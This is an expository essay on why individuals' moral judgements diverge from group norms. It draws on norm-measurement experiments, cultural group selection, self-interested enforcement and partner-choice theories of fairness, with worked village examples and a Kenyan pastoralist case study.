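# Why personal moral judgements and group norms diverge: evolutionary accounts and evidence

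## Personal moral judgements, group norms and the ways they can differ

A moral judgement is a view that an act is right or wrong, fair or unfair. People form these judgements as individuals, but they also live under the rules of families, villages, firms and nations, and they enforce those rules on one another. Their personal judgements often differ from the rules. Philosophers, economists, anthropologists and evolutionary biologists have tried to explain how a group can maintain a rule that many of its members think is wrong, and why humans evolved to obey such rules and punish those who break them.

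Suppose the households in a village share a pasture. By custom, each may graze animals in proportion to the land it owns, so the largest landowners graze the most cattle. One herder, who owns little land, thinks this is unjust and that every household should have an equal share. She still keeps to her quota, and when a neighbour sneaks two extra cows onto the pasture, she scolds him in front of the others.

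Her belief in equal shares is a *personal norm*, an individual's belief about the right thing to do in a situation, whatever others think. In *Personal norms — and not only social norms — shape economic behavior*, the economists Bašić and Verrina (2020) add that people penalise themselves for breaking a personal norm, through guilt or a lower opinion of themselves. The quota by land is a *group norm* (called a "social norm" in most of the literature), a rule that members of a group know, expect one another to follow, and back with approval or sanctions. Two beliefs help hold the herder to her quota. Her belief that the other households keep to their quotas is an *empirical expectation*, a belief about what others in the group will do. Her belief that they think she ought to keep to hers is a *normative expectation*, a belief about what others in the group think is right.

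The vocabulary of expectations comes from the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri, who defined social norms in her chapter *The Rules We Live By* (2006). A rule is a social norm in a population, for a given type of situation, if enough people know that the rule exists and applies there, and if each of them prefers to follow it on condition that she believes enough others follow it and enough others expect her to. Some people also need to believe that the others may reward or punish them. How many is "enough" varies from person to person.

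Under this definition, a norm can exist even if nobody thinks R is a good rule. Bicchieri's example is a community of Muslim women who dislike the veil, each of whom wears it because she believes the others think she should. A norm can also exist without visible obedience. Bicchieri cites the anthropologist Colin Turnbull's account of the Ik, starving hunter-gatherers who mended their leaking roofs at night so that no neighbour could offer help and create a debt. They avoided the situations in which the norm of reciprocity applied, so nobody broke it.

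*Internalisation* is coming to follow a norm for its own sake, without need of outside reward or punishment. If the herder would keep her cows off the grass on a moonless night, with no chance of discovery, she has probably internalised the quota. Her scolding is weaker evidence, since she may simply resent a neighbour who takes what she gives up. A person can also internalise a norm, and feel the urge to enforce it, while judging it wrong. *The Psychology of Normative Cognition*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes a man who sincerely endorses feminism but still catches himself measuring women's conduct against the sexist norms he wants to be rid of.

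Suppose, finally, that the village meets to decide whether to fine the neighbour. Its decision is a *collective judgement*, a moral verdict that a group reaches by discussion or vote. This differs from a group norm, which can last for centuries without any such meeting.

### Three gaps

When people complain that a group's morals differ from those of its members, they may have any of three comparisons in mind.

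One difference is between a person's own view and the rule in force, as when the herder complains about the quota. Law and custom can complicate this difference when they conflict. Bicchieri describes a society in which many individuals condemn corruption and the law forbids bribing officials, yet bribery is widespread and tolerated. An observer who knew that someone there condemns corruption could not tell from this whether she would pay a bribe.

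People's moral judgements can differ from what their group does even when everyone agrees about what is right. *Norms and norm change* (Alger, 2025) models a group whose members can each choose an act that benefits everybody. Suppose the group has ten people, and contributing takes 4 units of payoff from the contributor but gives 1 unit to each of the ten. If all contribute, each ends up with 10 − 4 = 6; if none do, each has 0; a lone contributor has 1 − 4 = −3. Alger's individuals form their personal norms by asking what would happen if everyone acted as they do, so all ten hold that contributing is right. They may also dislike sacrificing more than others, in which case they contribute only if they believe that a large enough share of the others will. If nobody is willing to go first, two outcomes are stable: everyone contributes, or no one does although all ten think they should. Conversely,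 when an act takes more from the contributor than it gives to the whole group, everyone may keep doing it although each member thinks it wrong. Alger defines a "behavioural norm" as the most common behaviour, which is a weaker notion than a rule backed by sanctions, but a group can get stuck in either.

A person's view can also be compared with what she believes others think. The herder may believe that she is alone in disliking the quota, and she may be correct. But if most households dislike it and each believes that the rest approve, the village is in a state of pluralistic ignorance. Researchers cannot distinguish these cases from her testimony alone; they have to ask the other households. Such errors can be large. Bicchieri reports interviews with landlords in Oregon in the early 1970s, all of whom said they would rent to an unmarried couple but estimated that only half of other landlords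 would. These landlords misjudged one another's conduct, so mistakes about opinion need to be checked separately.

A group's verdict can also differ from its members' separate views. Discussion can change people's minds, and researchers have measured this effect in experiments, but the verdict can differ even when everyone's view stays the same. If five of nine herders want no fine for the neighbour and four want a fine of nine goats, a majority vote yields no fine, while averaging yields a fine of four goats, which none of them proposed. So a statement about what "the village thinks" is incomplete without the procedure used to combine the views.

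### How researchers measure them

To identify a group norm, researchers have to measure people's beliefs as well as their behaviour, because a behaviour can be common without being a norm. Most people brush their teeth every morning, for example, and would continue to do so whatever others did or expected.

Bašić and Verrina measured personal norms by asking participants to rate actions "according to your own opinion and independently of the opinion of others", on a six-point scale from very inappropriate to very appropriate. They didn't pay participants for accuracy, because a person's own opinion can't be checked against an outside fact. Participants could therefore give answers that sounded respectable instead of their real opinions.

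It is easier to reward accuracy when measuring expectations, since a guess about other people can turn out right or wrong. A researcher can pay the herder for correctly guessing how many households kept to their quotas last month. To measure normative expectations, Bicchieri and the economist Erte Xiao devised a two-step procedure. Participants first report, without pay, which action they think is most appropriate, and then earn money for correctly predicting what the others reported. Kimbrough and co-authors (2024) point out in *Measuring Norms* that if people change their answers in the first step to look good, the second step may reward accurate predictions of insincere answers.

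The two kinds of expectation do not influence behaviour equally. Bicchieri and Xiao (2009), in *Do the right thing*, manipulated both in dictator games, in which one player, the dictator, divides a sum of money and the other has no say. When the two conflicted, dictators' beliefs about what other dictators did predicted their choices. Beliefs about what other dictators thought right had no significant effect once the analysis controlled for beliefs about what they did. In teaching slides, Bicchieri (2016) says that diagnosing a social norm also requires establishing whether people's preference to conform depends on these expectations. One way to find out is to ask people what they would do if everyone else stopped.

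In *Identifying Social Norms Using Coordination Games* (2013), Krupka and Weber recruited 199 people from the participant pools of three American universities. Each read about a person, A, who could divide $10 with an anonymous person, B, and rated every possible action on a four-point scale of social appropriateness. The experimenters then drew one action at random and paid a bonus of $5 or $10 to anyone whose rating of it matched the most common one in the session. This makes the task a coordination game, in which a shared norm lets strangers match each other's ratings. A participant who privately thinks giving $4 is stingy, but expects most others to choose "somewhat appropriate", has the best chance of a bonus by choosing that too.

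Some participants read a version in which A starts with all $10 and may give some away. Others read a version in which A and B start with $5 each and A may give or take. To end with $6 for A and $4 for B, A must give $4 in the first version and take $1 in the second. The ratings (rounded percentages) were as follows.

| Action | Very inappropriate (−1) | Somewhat inappropriate (−1/3) | Somewhat appropriate (1/3) | Very appropriate (1) | Mean |
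|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Give $4" | 3% | 30% | 61% | 7% | 0.14 |
| "Take $1" | 12% | 46% | 36% | 7% | −0.09 |

The mean for giving is 0.03 × (−1) + 0.30 × (−1/3) + 0.61 × (1/3) + 0.07 × 1, or about 0.14. The money is divided the same way in both cases, yet participants expected one another to approve mildly of the giving and disapprove mildly of the taking. Krupka and Weber used such ratings to analyse the choices of other people who played for real money, and estimated that players would give up roughly $5 to do something socially appropriate rather than inappropriate. They call the rating a "collective judgment", although their participants never conferred or voted. To observe a verdict reached together, a researcher has to convene a group and record what it decides.

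Erkut, Nosenzo and Sefton (2015), in *Identifying social norms using coordination games*, obtained stable ratings from the coordination task whether they asked dictators, recipients or uninvolved third parties, which suggests that people do not just report what suits their own role. Huffman, Kohno and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring social norm variation across contexts*, repeated the comparison of giving and taking in an online study of 751 Americans and found the same difference. But nearly half of those given the coordination task misunderstood it at first, and payment made no significant difference to the ratings. Simply asking people what is socially appropriate predicted real choices best, by a small margin. Huffman and colleagues advise against relying on this question where a norm is controversial, because personal opinion may then influence the answer. This limitation is important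 here because members and their groups are most likely to differ over controversial norms.

Bašić and Verrina asked 250 participants in Cologne to rate the possible actions in four money games twice, once according to their own opinion and once according to what they believed society's opinion to be. Participants were paid for matching the most common answer when they rated society's opinion. The two ratings were correlated, at between 0.65 and 0.76, but differed in about half of all cases. About four weeks later the same people played the games, and both ratings helped to predict their choices. When participants knew that they would have to announce their decisions aloud, society's perceived opinion carried more weight on average, while the weight of their personal opinion did not change significantly. The study used small stakes in a laboratory, and it compared people's own views with their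 beliefs about others' views, so it does not show how many participants judged society's opinion correctly.

### Genes, learning and the content of norms

Natural selection among individuals makes a heritable trait more common when it helps its bearers leave more offspring. Biological altruism, which raises another's reproductive success while lowering one's own, therefore needs explaining. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Morality and Evolutionary Biology* lists the standard explanations. Under kin selection, a gene for helping spreads because the help goes to relatives who are likely to carry the same gene. William Hamilton's condition for this is *rb* > *c*, where *c* is the number of offspring the helper loses, *b* is the number the recipient gains and *r* is their relatedness, which is one half for full siblings. Giving up one offspring to help a full brother meets the condition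 if he gains more than two. Under reciprocity, helping benefits the helper because the partner returns the favour later, or because onlookers treat a known helper well. Some theorists add selection between groups.

These processes may explain sympathy, loyalty and resentment of cheats, but they do not by themselves produce a rule about how many cows a household may graze. The herder learned that rule from other people. What people learn from each other also evolves, because they copy some things more readily than others. Researchers posit a conformity bias, a tendency to adopt what most of the community does, and a prestige bias, a tendency to imitate successful and high-ranking people. A rule can therefore spread because it is already common or because admired people follow it, whether or not it benefits the person who copies it.

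A shared evolved capacity for norms does not imply shared moral views, partly because, on the usual account, humans evolved to learn whichever rules are local. Every known society appears to have norms, and children everywhere start learning, obeying and enforcing them early, but the same infant would have learned different rules if raised two valleys away. Experience also varies within a village. Bašić and Verrina mention people who move to a new society and obey its norms while privately holding to the old ones, and parents who teach their children moral convictions that conflict with those of the people around them.

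Knowing how humans acquired the capacity for moral judgement does not settle where their particular judgements come from. Selection may have favoured the capacity, while people work out much of the content by reasoning, as they do in physics. Or the capacity may be a by-product of general intelligence, while evolved feelings such as partiality to kin shape what people judge. Philosophers and biologists still disagree about how far evolution explains the capacity and how far it explains the content.

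### Explaining a judgement and justifying it

Suppose an anthropologist shows that the land quota persists because big landowners can punish anyone who breaks it, and that the herder favours equal shares because she would gain by them. These findings would explain the quota and the herder's judgement, but they would not settle how the village ought to divide its pasture. "Morality" can mean facts about what people judge and do, which science can explain, or how people really ought to live, and a causal history does not by itself answer that second question.

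The two inquiries can still affect each other. Many philosophers hold that there are moral truths and that people sometimes grasp them. If they are right, people may believe slavery is wrong partly because they have seen that it is, and an explanation purely in terms of selection would leave this out. Others argue that an evolutionary origin is a reason to doubt moral beliefs.

In *Morality*, Barrett (2026) attributes to the tradition of the sociologist Émile Durkheim, and to theories of cultural evolution, the view that morality is whatever people agree on, so the group cannot be mistaken. Moral realists reply that a whole community can be wrong. On the Durkheimian view, if the village agrees on the quota by land, the herder is wrong. But "agrees" could mean that most households privately endorse the quota, that most believe the others endorse it, or that a meeting voted to keep it, and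 these may not all be true in the same village.

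## Rules shaped by competition between groups and power within them

The herder's village could have divided its pasture in many ways. Evolutionary researchers have two main explanations for why a village ends up with one rule rather than another. Villages that allotted grazing by landholding may have kept their grass and prospered, while villages with other rules ruined theirs. Or the largest landowners may have wanted the quota and been able to make everyone else comply. These explanations also differ over who is likely to think a rule wrong, and why.

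One explanation for group norms is *cultural group selection*, in which norms spread because the groups that hold them outlast or outgrow other groups, or because other groups copy them. Another is *self-interested enforcement*, the hypothesis that rules reflect the interests of those with the most power to enforce them.

### Punishment can hold almost any rule in place

Cultural group selection requires groups to have different rules and to keep them for a long time. Those differences can erode when people move or marry between groups and bring their habits along. Migration steadily mixes genes because migrants cannot change theirs, but cultural differences can persist if migrants adopt local customs. *Cultural group selection and human cooperation*, a review of the theory, lists two forces that might lead them to do this: biases in learning, such as a tendency to conform, and punishment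 of people who violate shared standards.

Conformity may do less than norm reinforcement to keep groups different. *Norm reinforcement, not conformity or environmental factors* describes an earlier model in which people's preferences for easier or more appealing behaviours tended to outweigh conformity and erode the differences between groups. The paper predicts that groups stay different because their members reinforce norms in one another.

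The classic result on punishment comes from a 1992 paper by the anthropologist Robert Boyd and the ecologist Peter Richerson, *Punishment allows the evolution of cooperation (or anything else) in sizable groups*. The words in brackets matter because they mean that punishment can sustain rules that do not benefit the group. Suppose that in a village of 30 households, a household loses 10 by obeying a certain rule, but if it breaks the rule, each of its 29 neighbours imposes a loss of 1. Breaking the rule then means a loss of 29, so the household does better to obey, even if the rule benefits no one.

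If the rule is to spend some days each year clearing the irrigation ditch, each household's work might bring a gain of 1 to each of the other 29. When everyone obeys, a household gains 29 from the others' work and loses 10 by doing its own, leaving it with 19. If it alone shirks, it still gains 29 but loses 29 to its neighbours' punishments, and ends with 0. If the rule is instead to burn part of the harvest, a household that obeys also loses 10, but nobody benefits. It ends with −10, while one that refuses ends with −29, so obeying is better by 19 under either rule.

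This calculation does not include anyone's opinion of the rule. All 30 households could think burning grain is foolish, and each would still do it if it expected more than ten neighbours to punish a refusal. A household that stopped in order to set a better example would lose the same 29 as one that stopped out of laziness.

But neighbours have reasons not to punish anyone. Fining or scolding people takes time and makes enemies, and a household benefits from a clear ditch whether or not it did any of the punishing. Each household therefore does best by clearing its own stretch and leaving the punishing to others, which researchers call the second-order free-rider problem. Henrich and Boyd (2001) note that even if punishers personally gain more than they lose by punishing, punishment cannot become more than modestly common, because cooperators who never punish exploit those who do.

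*Group Cooperation without Group Selection* (Krasnow, Delton and colleagues, 2015) describes two models by Boyd and Richerson. In one, punishers induced free riders to cooperate, and the population settled into a mixture of punishers, cooperators who did not punish, and free riders. In the other, punishers also punished anyone who failed to punish. A household that did not punish might then save 1 or 2 but lose up to 29. This second layer of punishment allows a group to enforce cooperation or "anything else".

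Krasnow and colleagues doubt that real people punish others merely for declining to punish. They simulated groups of 5 to 25 agents over 10,000 generations. Agents could belong to several overlapping groups and could punish some free riders some of the time. A punished free rider then cooperated whenever the agent who had punished it was present. Under these conditions, punishers gained more than they lost by punishing, and cooperation evolved without selection between groups. If people punish because they benefit from it, they have a reason to enforce ditch-clearing but not the burning of grain, so the content of rules would not be arbitrary. But the simulated agents could punish only free riders, never cooperators, so the simulations don't show whether a harmful rule could survive.

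### How competition could select among rules

If ditch-clearing and grain-burning are equally stable, punishment cannot explain why so many real rules help people cooperate. The theory of cultural group selection adds competition between groups to the explanation. Singh, Wrangham and Glowacki (2017), who criticise the theory's wider claims, set out its logic in *Self-Interest and the Design of Rules* as three premises: a group's culture affects its success, its success determines how far its culture spreads, and groups keep their cultures over time. Each household has a payoff of 19 in the ditch-clearing village and −10 in the grain-burning village. The ditch-clearers can therefore raise more children, seize land, or attract families who no longer want to burn their grain, and the grain-burners may decide to copy them. After enough time, most villages in the region clear ditches.

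Competition between groups need not involve war. *Culture and group-functional punishment behaviour* points out that groups also compete when people imitate prestigious neighbours, or when some groups grow faster or attract more migrants. It treats competition as necessary for helpful norms in particular to evolve, because punishment and reputation can equally well stabilise food taboos, clothing customs and practices as damaging as female genital cutting.

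*Human large-scale cooperation as a product of competition between cultural groups* (Handley and Mathew, 2020) gives an example that shows why one person cannot change a norm alone. One population forbids stealing livestock from anyone who follows the same norm, while another forbids stealing only from relatives. Herders in the first population lose fewer animals, so that population should grow at the other's expense. But a single herder in the second population gains nothing by adopting the wider rule, since his neighbours will still steal from him and may penalise him for it. To benefit, he has to move to the first population, or most of his neighbours have to change at the same time.

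It is uncertain how strongly competition favours cooperative groups. *Super-additive cooperation* (Efferson, Bernhard and colleagues, 2024) used models and a behavioural experiment to examine the two standard explanations of why people cooperate even with someone they will never meet again: competition between groups, and a psychology that evolved when people dealt with the same partners repeatedly. Neither mechanism reliably supported cooperation.

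If competition does favour rules that help the group, some of those rules will conflict with feelings that evolved for other reasons. Richerson and Boyd argue that our distant ancestors lived in small groups organised around kinship and reciprocity, and that over the past several hundred thousand years culture and genes together produced the social instincts needed for tribe-sized societies. Large states arose much later. On this view, state institutions often conflict with the older feelings, and complex societies function only because cultural evolution has produced ways to manage those feelings without removing them.

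Bans on nepotism are a good example. Suppose the village pays a warden to fine anyone whose cows stray onto the pasture, and villages with impartial wardens keep their grass. The warden finds his brother's cows there. Kin selection can favour sparing the brother regardless of what the other 28 households lose, unless they are relatives too. The warden may feel that fining his brother would be a betrayal, even though the village regards sparing him as corruption.

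If a group's rules arose this way, rich and poor alike should have misgivings about them, mostly where a rule requires people to treat relatives and friends like anybody else. The warden's critics would feel as he does if the cows belonged to their own brothers. People may also dislike rules that help nobody and that competition has not yet eliminated. Neither objection depends on the rule favouring some members over others.

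### Four pastoral peoples in Kenya

Handley and Mathew tested one implication of the theory among the Borana, Rendille, Samburu and Turkana, who herd livestock in northern Kenya and compete for pasture and water. If competition between culturally different groups shapes norms of cooperation, people should feel more obliged to cooperate with strangers from culturally similar groups than with strangers from dissimilar ones.

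To measure cultural difference, they asked 759 people from nine clans whether they agreed with 49 statements about cooperation, crime, raiding, family life and customs that mark membership of a group. For each pair of groups they calculated a statistic called cultural *F*<sub>ST</sub>, the share of the total variation in answers that lies between the groups. With equal samples from two groups, the formula for one statement is

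*F*<sub>ST</sub> = [½(*p*₁ − *p̄*)² + ½(*p*₂ − *p̄*)²] / [*p̄*(1 − *p̄*)],

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the proportions who agree in each group and *p̄* is the proportion who agree overall. If 70% agree in one group and 30% in the other, *p̄* is 0.5, the numerator is 0.04, the denominator is 0.25 and *F*<sub>ST</sub> is 0.16. A value of 0 means that the two groups agree with the statement equally often, and a value of 1 means that everyone in one group agrees with it and everyone in the other disagrees.

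Average cultural *F*<sub>ST</sub> values ranged from 0.087 to 0.215 between ethnic groups, and from 0.002 to 0.058 between clans of the same ethnic group or between territorial sections of the Turkana. For comparison, the largest genetic *F*<sub>ST</sub> in a study of 27 adjacent ethnic groups in the Democratic Republic of the Congo was 0.002. Selection between groups can therefore act on far more cultural than genetic variation.

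The same figures show wide disagreement within groups. Even for the most dissimilar pair of peoples, nearly four fifths of the variation in normative beliefs was among members of the same people. In the example with a value of 0.16, three in ten members of each group disagree with their own majority. Handley and Mathew recorded whether respondents agreed with each statement, which is closer to a personal norm than to a belief about what others think. So these societies maintain their norms even though their members give quite different answers to questions about right and wrong.

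To measure cooperation, Handley and Mathew used 16 short stories in which the main character could help or harm a stranger, for instance by sharing a well or stealing livestock. They varied whether the stranger came from the same clan, another clan or another ethnic group, and asked respondents whether the character had acted rightly. As cultural *F*<sub>ST</sub> between the character's group and the stranger's rose from 0.05 to 0.15, the predicted probability of endorsing the cooperative act fell by nearly half. Geographic distance had no significant effect in the same analysis.

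Cultural group selection predicts this pattern, but the evidence is correlational. Distance and cultural difference were correlated at 0.93, so the analysis had little information to separate their effects. Handley and Mathew answer that differences in raiding norms predicted cooperation best and were the least correlated with distance, at 0.63. A survey at one point in time also cannot rule out the reverse, that groups that get on well mix more and come to share norms.

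The Rendille and the Samburu did not fit the pattern. The Rendille endorsed cooperation with the Samburu more often than with another Rendille clan, although they were culturally closer to the other clan. The Rendille are few and militarily weak, and depend on staying friendly with their stronger neighbours. Handley and Mathew suggest that deliberation among elders may have shaped this norm. If so, the Rendille made the rule after working out what would serve their interests.

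### Rules made by those who can enforce them

Singh and colleagues base their hypothesis on deliberate action of this kind. By rules they mean much the same as group norms. They assume that people can judge how others' behaviour affects their own interests, and tend to prefer behaviour that serves those interests. They also assume that people use whatever means they have, such as punishment, reward, reputation or deception, to get others to behave that way, and that people differ in how well they can enforce what they want.

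The models behind cultural group selection tend to leave out two of these factors. People in the models enforce a norm for reasons unrelated to whether it benefits them, and they all lose the same amount when they punish someone. Suppose instead that power is unequal in the village of 30 households. The largest landowner can impose a loss of 15 on any other household by refusing to lend it oxen, while each of the others can impose a loss of only 0.2 on him. A rule that benefits the landowner and leaves every other household 10 worse off will hold even if he alone enforces it. A rule that leaves the landowner 10 worse off will fail even if all 29 of his neighbours punish him for breaking it, because together they can impose a loss of only 5.8.

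Singh and colleagues predict that rules emerge when powerful people enforce their preferences. For example, after a man among the Cheyenne of the North American plains borrowed another's horse without permission, the chiefs settled the quarrel and announced that from then on nobody could borrow a horse without asking. They said they would whip anyone who tried to keep one. The case shows people in a small society designing a rule and understanding what it would do. Some supporters of cultural group selection have thought such design too rare to matter. The rule protected anyone who owned a horse, so the case does not show the chiefs favouring themselves.

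If power within a group shapes its rules, the rules should also benefit the powerful. In a 1960 study of taboos in Madagascar, the ethnographer Ruud recorded 39 rules about authority in the household, most of which governed how a man's wife and children had to behave towards him. Children were not to eat before their father, say his name, walk in front of him or tap him on the shoulder. A son had to pay his father before shaving off his beard. None of them could bring a case against him, even when he was in the wrong. Families enforced the rules by expulsion and threats of supernatural harm, such as an early death for anyone who ate first. When the father died, his privileges usually passed to the eldest son.

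Food taboos favour men, elders or both among the Sirionó and Sanumá of South America, the Aranda of Australia, the Hadza of Tanzania and the Etoro of Papua New Guinea. Where a taboo reserves good meat for the old, a young man who resents it will benefit from it if he lives long enough. His objections would probably fade with age, which researchers could check by surveying a single village.

The most useful case is the anthropologist Edmund Leach's comparison of Kachin villages in highland Burma, because it compares unequal and more equal communities within a single people. In the networks called *gumsa*, lineages had ranks and one chief controlled all the settlements. Villagers unrelated to him owed him an upper hind leg of every four-footed animal they killed, offences against high-ranking people required more compensation, and only the chief could perform major sacrifices. In *gumlao* networks,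 lineages considered themselves equal, villagers owed their headmen no tribute, compensation did not depend on rank, and each village made its own sacrifices.

Other predictions concern how the degree of inequality affects rules. In a comparison of 19 Polynesian societies, chiefs in the most stratified societies used force freely against their own people, the rules directed more food to chiefs and gentry, and commoners lost their property rights. Rulers can show more restraint when they share interests with their subjects. Under the Inca, a labour tax called the *mit'a* supported the king and the priesthood, but also towns and a postal service. Spanish rulers, who had less reason to care how the population fared in the long run, made communities send a seventh of their adult men to the silver and mercury mines.

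Where no one dominates, Singh and colleagues expect people to bargain as equals, recognising standards that benefit them all and enforcing them together. Fishermen in Alanya, Turkey, spent ten years developing a system of drawing lots for fishing spots and rotating among them, and they dealt with violators in the coffee house. Enforcing rules together works best when people depend on one another and see each other often. Of two similar Israeli settlements, the one whose members lived communally could rely on public opinion to keep order, while the one organised by separate households had to set up a judicial committee.

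If power shapes rules, a shift in power should change them. Among the Suri of East Africa, younger men acquired guns and wealth, and the institutions through which older men had kept order decayed. Something similar happened among the Enga of Papua New Guinea after young men obtained shotguns and M16s in the 1990s, although Enga leaders later began to restore order.

People should therefore object to rules that work against their interests. This would explain why the herder, who has little land, objects to the quota while the largest landowner finds it fair. It would also explain why she scolds the neighbour, since she loses grass to his extra cows. Experiments in which people favour whichever rule pays them support the same prediction. A harder test would be people whose judgements go against their interests, such as a large landowner who favours equal shares or a poor herder who sincerely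 defends the quota. Singh and colleagues accept that people internalise some rules, but they suggest that internalisation often follows enforcement. The herder's grandchildren might therefore come to believe in a quota that she merely obeys.

The powerful can be a majority rather than a small elite. The philosopher Cofnas (2020), in *Evolutionary Explanations and the Debunking of Moral Beliefs*, draws on work by the anthropologist Christopher Boehm to argue that majority coalitions controlled early human bands and deliberately imposed norms that promoted the common good. In such a band, the typical dissenter would be a strong hunter who wanted more than his share. Cofnas thinks that a strong enough coalition could impose almost any system of norms, but that systems that frustrate many people's evolved impulses are less stable because they provoke resistance. His account therefore allows for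 both the warden's reluctance to fine his brother and the herder's complaint.

### Weighing the two accounts

The evidence for self-interested enforcement consists mostly of examples. Singh and colleagues found societies in which rules favour fathers, elders or chiefs, but they did not draw a sample of rules and count how many favour the strong. Ruud recorded more than 600 Malagasy prohibitions and prescriptions, of which only 39 concern authority. Another 94 concern animals, 57 pregnancy and birth, and 25 the building of tombs. Some of these may also serve somebody's interests, but a researcher would have to classify all of them to find out, preferably without knowing who held power.

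The hypothesis is also flexible, because Singh and colleagues define interests broadly enough to include food, sex, prestige, power and social relationships, and say that rules should benefit the *perceived* self-interest of the powerful. So one can find a beneficiary for almost any rule after the fact. Their response to a study of the Tsimane, forager-farmers in Bolivia, shows a similar problem. The hypothesis implies that sharing norms weaken when people depend less on one another, as they might once they enter a market economy. Among the Tsimane, however, greater involvement in markets did not go with weaker sharing norms. Singh and colleagues reply that markets had not made these families less dependent on each other. They may be right, but the prediction would be more convincing if someone had measured dependence beforehand.

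Even the Kachin comparison does not establish the direction of causation. A chief who receives a leg of every animal can feed more followers, so the tribute may be a source of his power as well as a result of it. Singh and colleagues treat the distribution of power as given, although they acknowledge that rules can change it.

Cultural group selection has difficulty explaining rules that favour chiefs and fathers. A rule that sons must pay before shaving has no obvious benefit for the group. A defender could say that it is one of the many arbitrary rules that punishment can stabilise, but this would not explain why such payments go to fathers much more often than to sons. A defender could also say that hierarchy makes groups stronger and brings privileges with it. This may be true of some states, but it needs evidence in each case.

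Singh and colleagues argue that the distribution of power explains why merchant and pirate ships had different rules, and that cultural group selection, as its supporters currently formulate it, has difficulty doing so. Merchant ship owners hired captains who could legally use force on their crews, and the rules on board were autocratic and favoured the captain. Pirates owned their ships jointly, and no law authorised one man to beat the others. Their rules were more democratic and included systems for sharing.

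Handley and Mathew use cattle raiding to challenge the idea that people make rules to suit themselves. Turkana norms promote raids on other peoples but deter theft from nearly a million fellow Turkana, most of whom any given herder will never meet. Warriors who show cowardice on a raid face beatings and fines from their age mates. Yet raiding causes half of all deaths among adult men in the Kwatela area of Turkana. Herders know this, and elders periodically try to negotiate peace, so one would expect self-interested people to have a rule against these raids.

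This objection is serious but not decisive. The people who profit from raids may not be the ones who suffer from them, and young men may want cattle more than their elders want peace. A treaty also needs enforcers on both sides of the border, and Singh and colleagues expect collective enforcement to be weak where people share few interests. The size of the peaceful zone is harder for them to explain. No Turkana elder or coalition could police a million people, so something else has spread the same restraint among them, and selection between groups is a reasonable candidate. Handley and Mathew concede that they cannot tell from their data whether such selection acted directly on the norms or on a human psychology that then produced them.

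The dispute also concerns what motivates individuals. Powers, van Schaik and Lehmann review the literature in *Cooperation in large-scale human societies* and conclude that people dealing with non-relatives are largely self-interested. They therefore doubt that large societies rely on people habitually learning norms regardless of the consequences for themselves. Their "institutional path" hypothesis is that people change the rules of their interactions, by bargaining or by trial and error, until cooperating benefits them. On this account, a villager would clear the ditch because the village's rules would leave him worse off if he didn't.

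### When power and competition work together

Self-interested enforcement and cultural group selection mostly explain different things, so both can apply to the same rule. Self-interested enforcement explains how a rule arises and persists within a group, while cultural group selection explains how it spreads from one group to many. In the ancient Chinese state of Qin, the statesman Shang Yang introduced reforms to curb the slave-owning aristocracy and strengthen a rising class of landlords. The reforms also allowed the state to mobilise its resources on an unprecedented scale, and Qin went on to conquer its neighbours and found the first unified Chinese empire. The rules arose from a domestic power struggle and spread by conquest, and neither step required most of the people living under them to think them just.

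Enforcers can also copy rules from their neighbours even when those rules don't benefit the group. After Reconstruction, state legislatures in the American South copied racial segregation laws from one another until such laws covered the region. This resembles the imitation in theories of cultural group selection, but the legislators were looking for rules that would serve their own side.

Rules that serve only the rulers can weaken a group so much that it loses to others. Two successive prime ministers of Sierra Leone imposed extractive taxes while roads and schools fell apart, and one replaced the army with paramilitaries loyal to himself. When rebels crossed the border from Liberia in 1991, the state could not resist them. In such cases, competition between groups removes rules that people had good reason to hate, but only after they have suffered under those rules and then from the state's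 collapse.

Powerful people can also block better rules. Singh and colleagues cite the argument that Nicholas I of Russia and Franz Joseph I of Austria obstructed factories and railways because they feared that peasants gathered in towns would organise against them. A ruler who wants reform can also fail if the people who have to carry it out would lose by it. Peter the Great tried to copy the administrative institutions of more successful European states, with clear limits on each agency's authority, but provincial government still depended on officials who had no interest in limiting their own authority. If the herder's village voted for equal shares but the warden worked for the largest landowner, the vote would probably not change where the cattle grazed.

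## Moral judgement as an estimate of a fair bargain

Power may explain why the herder obeys the quota, and self-interest why she would like a different one, but she also calls the quota unfair and thinks the landowner ought to see this too. Several biologists and psychologists have proposed that people making such judgements are estimating the terms that everyone affected could accept in a negotiation. On this view, natural selection favoured people who estimated well, because those who offered acceptable terms got more out of cooperation.

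*Contractualism* is the philosophical view that right and wrong depend on what people would agree to. The evolutionary proposal is a psychological one: people often judge as contractualists would. This could be true even if contractualism is mistaken as a theory of how people ought to live.

### Choosing partners

Baumard, André and Sperber (2013), in *A mutualistic approach to morality*, trace the evolution of fairness to *partner choice*, people's ability to choose whom they cooperate with and to leave for someone better. For example, two equally skilled hunters might bring home 100 units of meat together and much less apart. If one insists on keeping 70, his partner gets 30 and will soon leave to hunt with somebody who offers 50. If he settles for 30, he will always find partners, but his family will eat less than theirs. Baumard argues in *The Origins of Fairness* that early humans faced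 this choice, and that sharing costs and benefits fairly was the best strategy because others excluded those who offered too little and exploited those who offered too much.

This explanation requires neither competition between groups nor punishment. A partner who abandons a greedy hunter does so for her own benefit, so the second-order free-rider problem does not arise. But people must be free to leave and able to find out how potential partners have treated others. If villagers have nowhere else to go, partner choice would put much less pressure on their chief to treat them fairly.

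It might also explain why people treat fair terms as binding, as if they had signed a contract, when no such contract exists. Baumard and colleagues call this the puzzle of the missing contract. They argue that competition for partners took the place of negotiation, and that selection left people with a sense of which terms others would accept.

Evolutionary models without partner choice also tend to produce equal division. In the Nash demand game, two players each name the share they want, and both get nothing if their demands exceed the total. Volkov (2026), in *A Morality Evolutionary Game Theory Can Model*, describes a version with 10 units in which players can demand 3, 5 or 7, and those who earn less than average switch to demands that earn more. From most starting points, everyone ends up demanding 5. The review *Methods, Models, and the Evolution of Moral Psychology* (2019) counts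 this among the central findings about the game. But a population can get stuck with three sevenths of its members demanding 3 and the rest demanding 7. Both groups then earn 3 on average, while a newcomer who demands 5 earns about 2.1 because she gets nothing when she meets someone who demands 7.

### A bargain between unequal partners

The hunters were equally skilled and the players of the demand game are interchangeable, so half each is the obvious fair division. Fair terms are less obvious when one party needs the deal more than the other.

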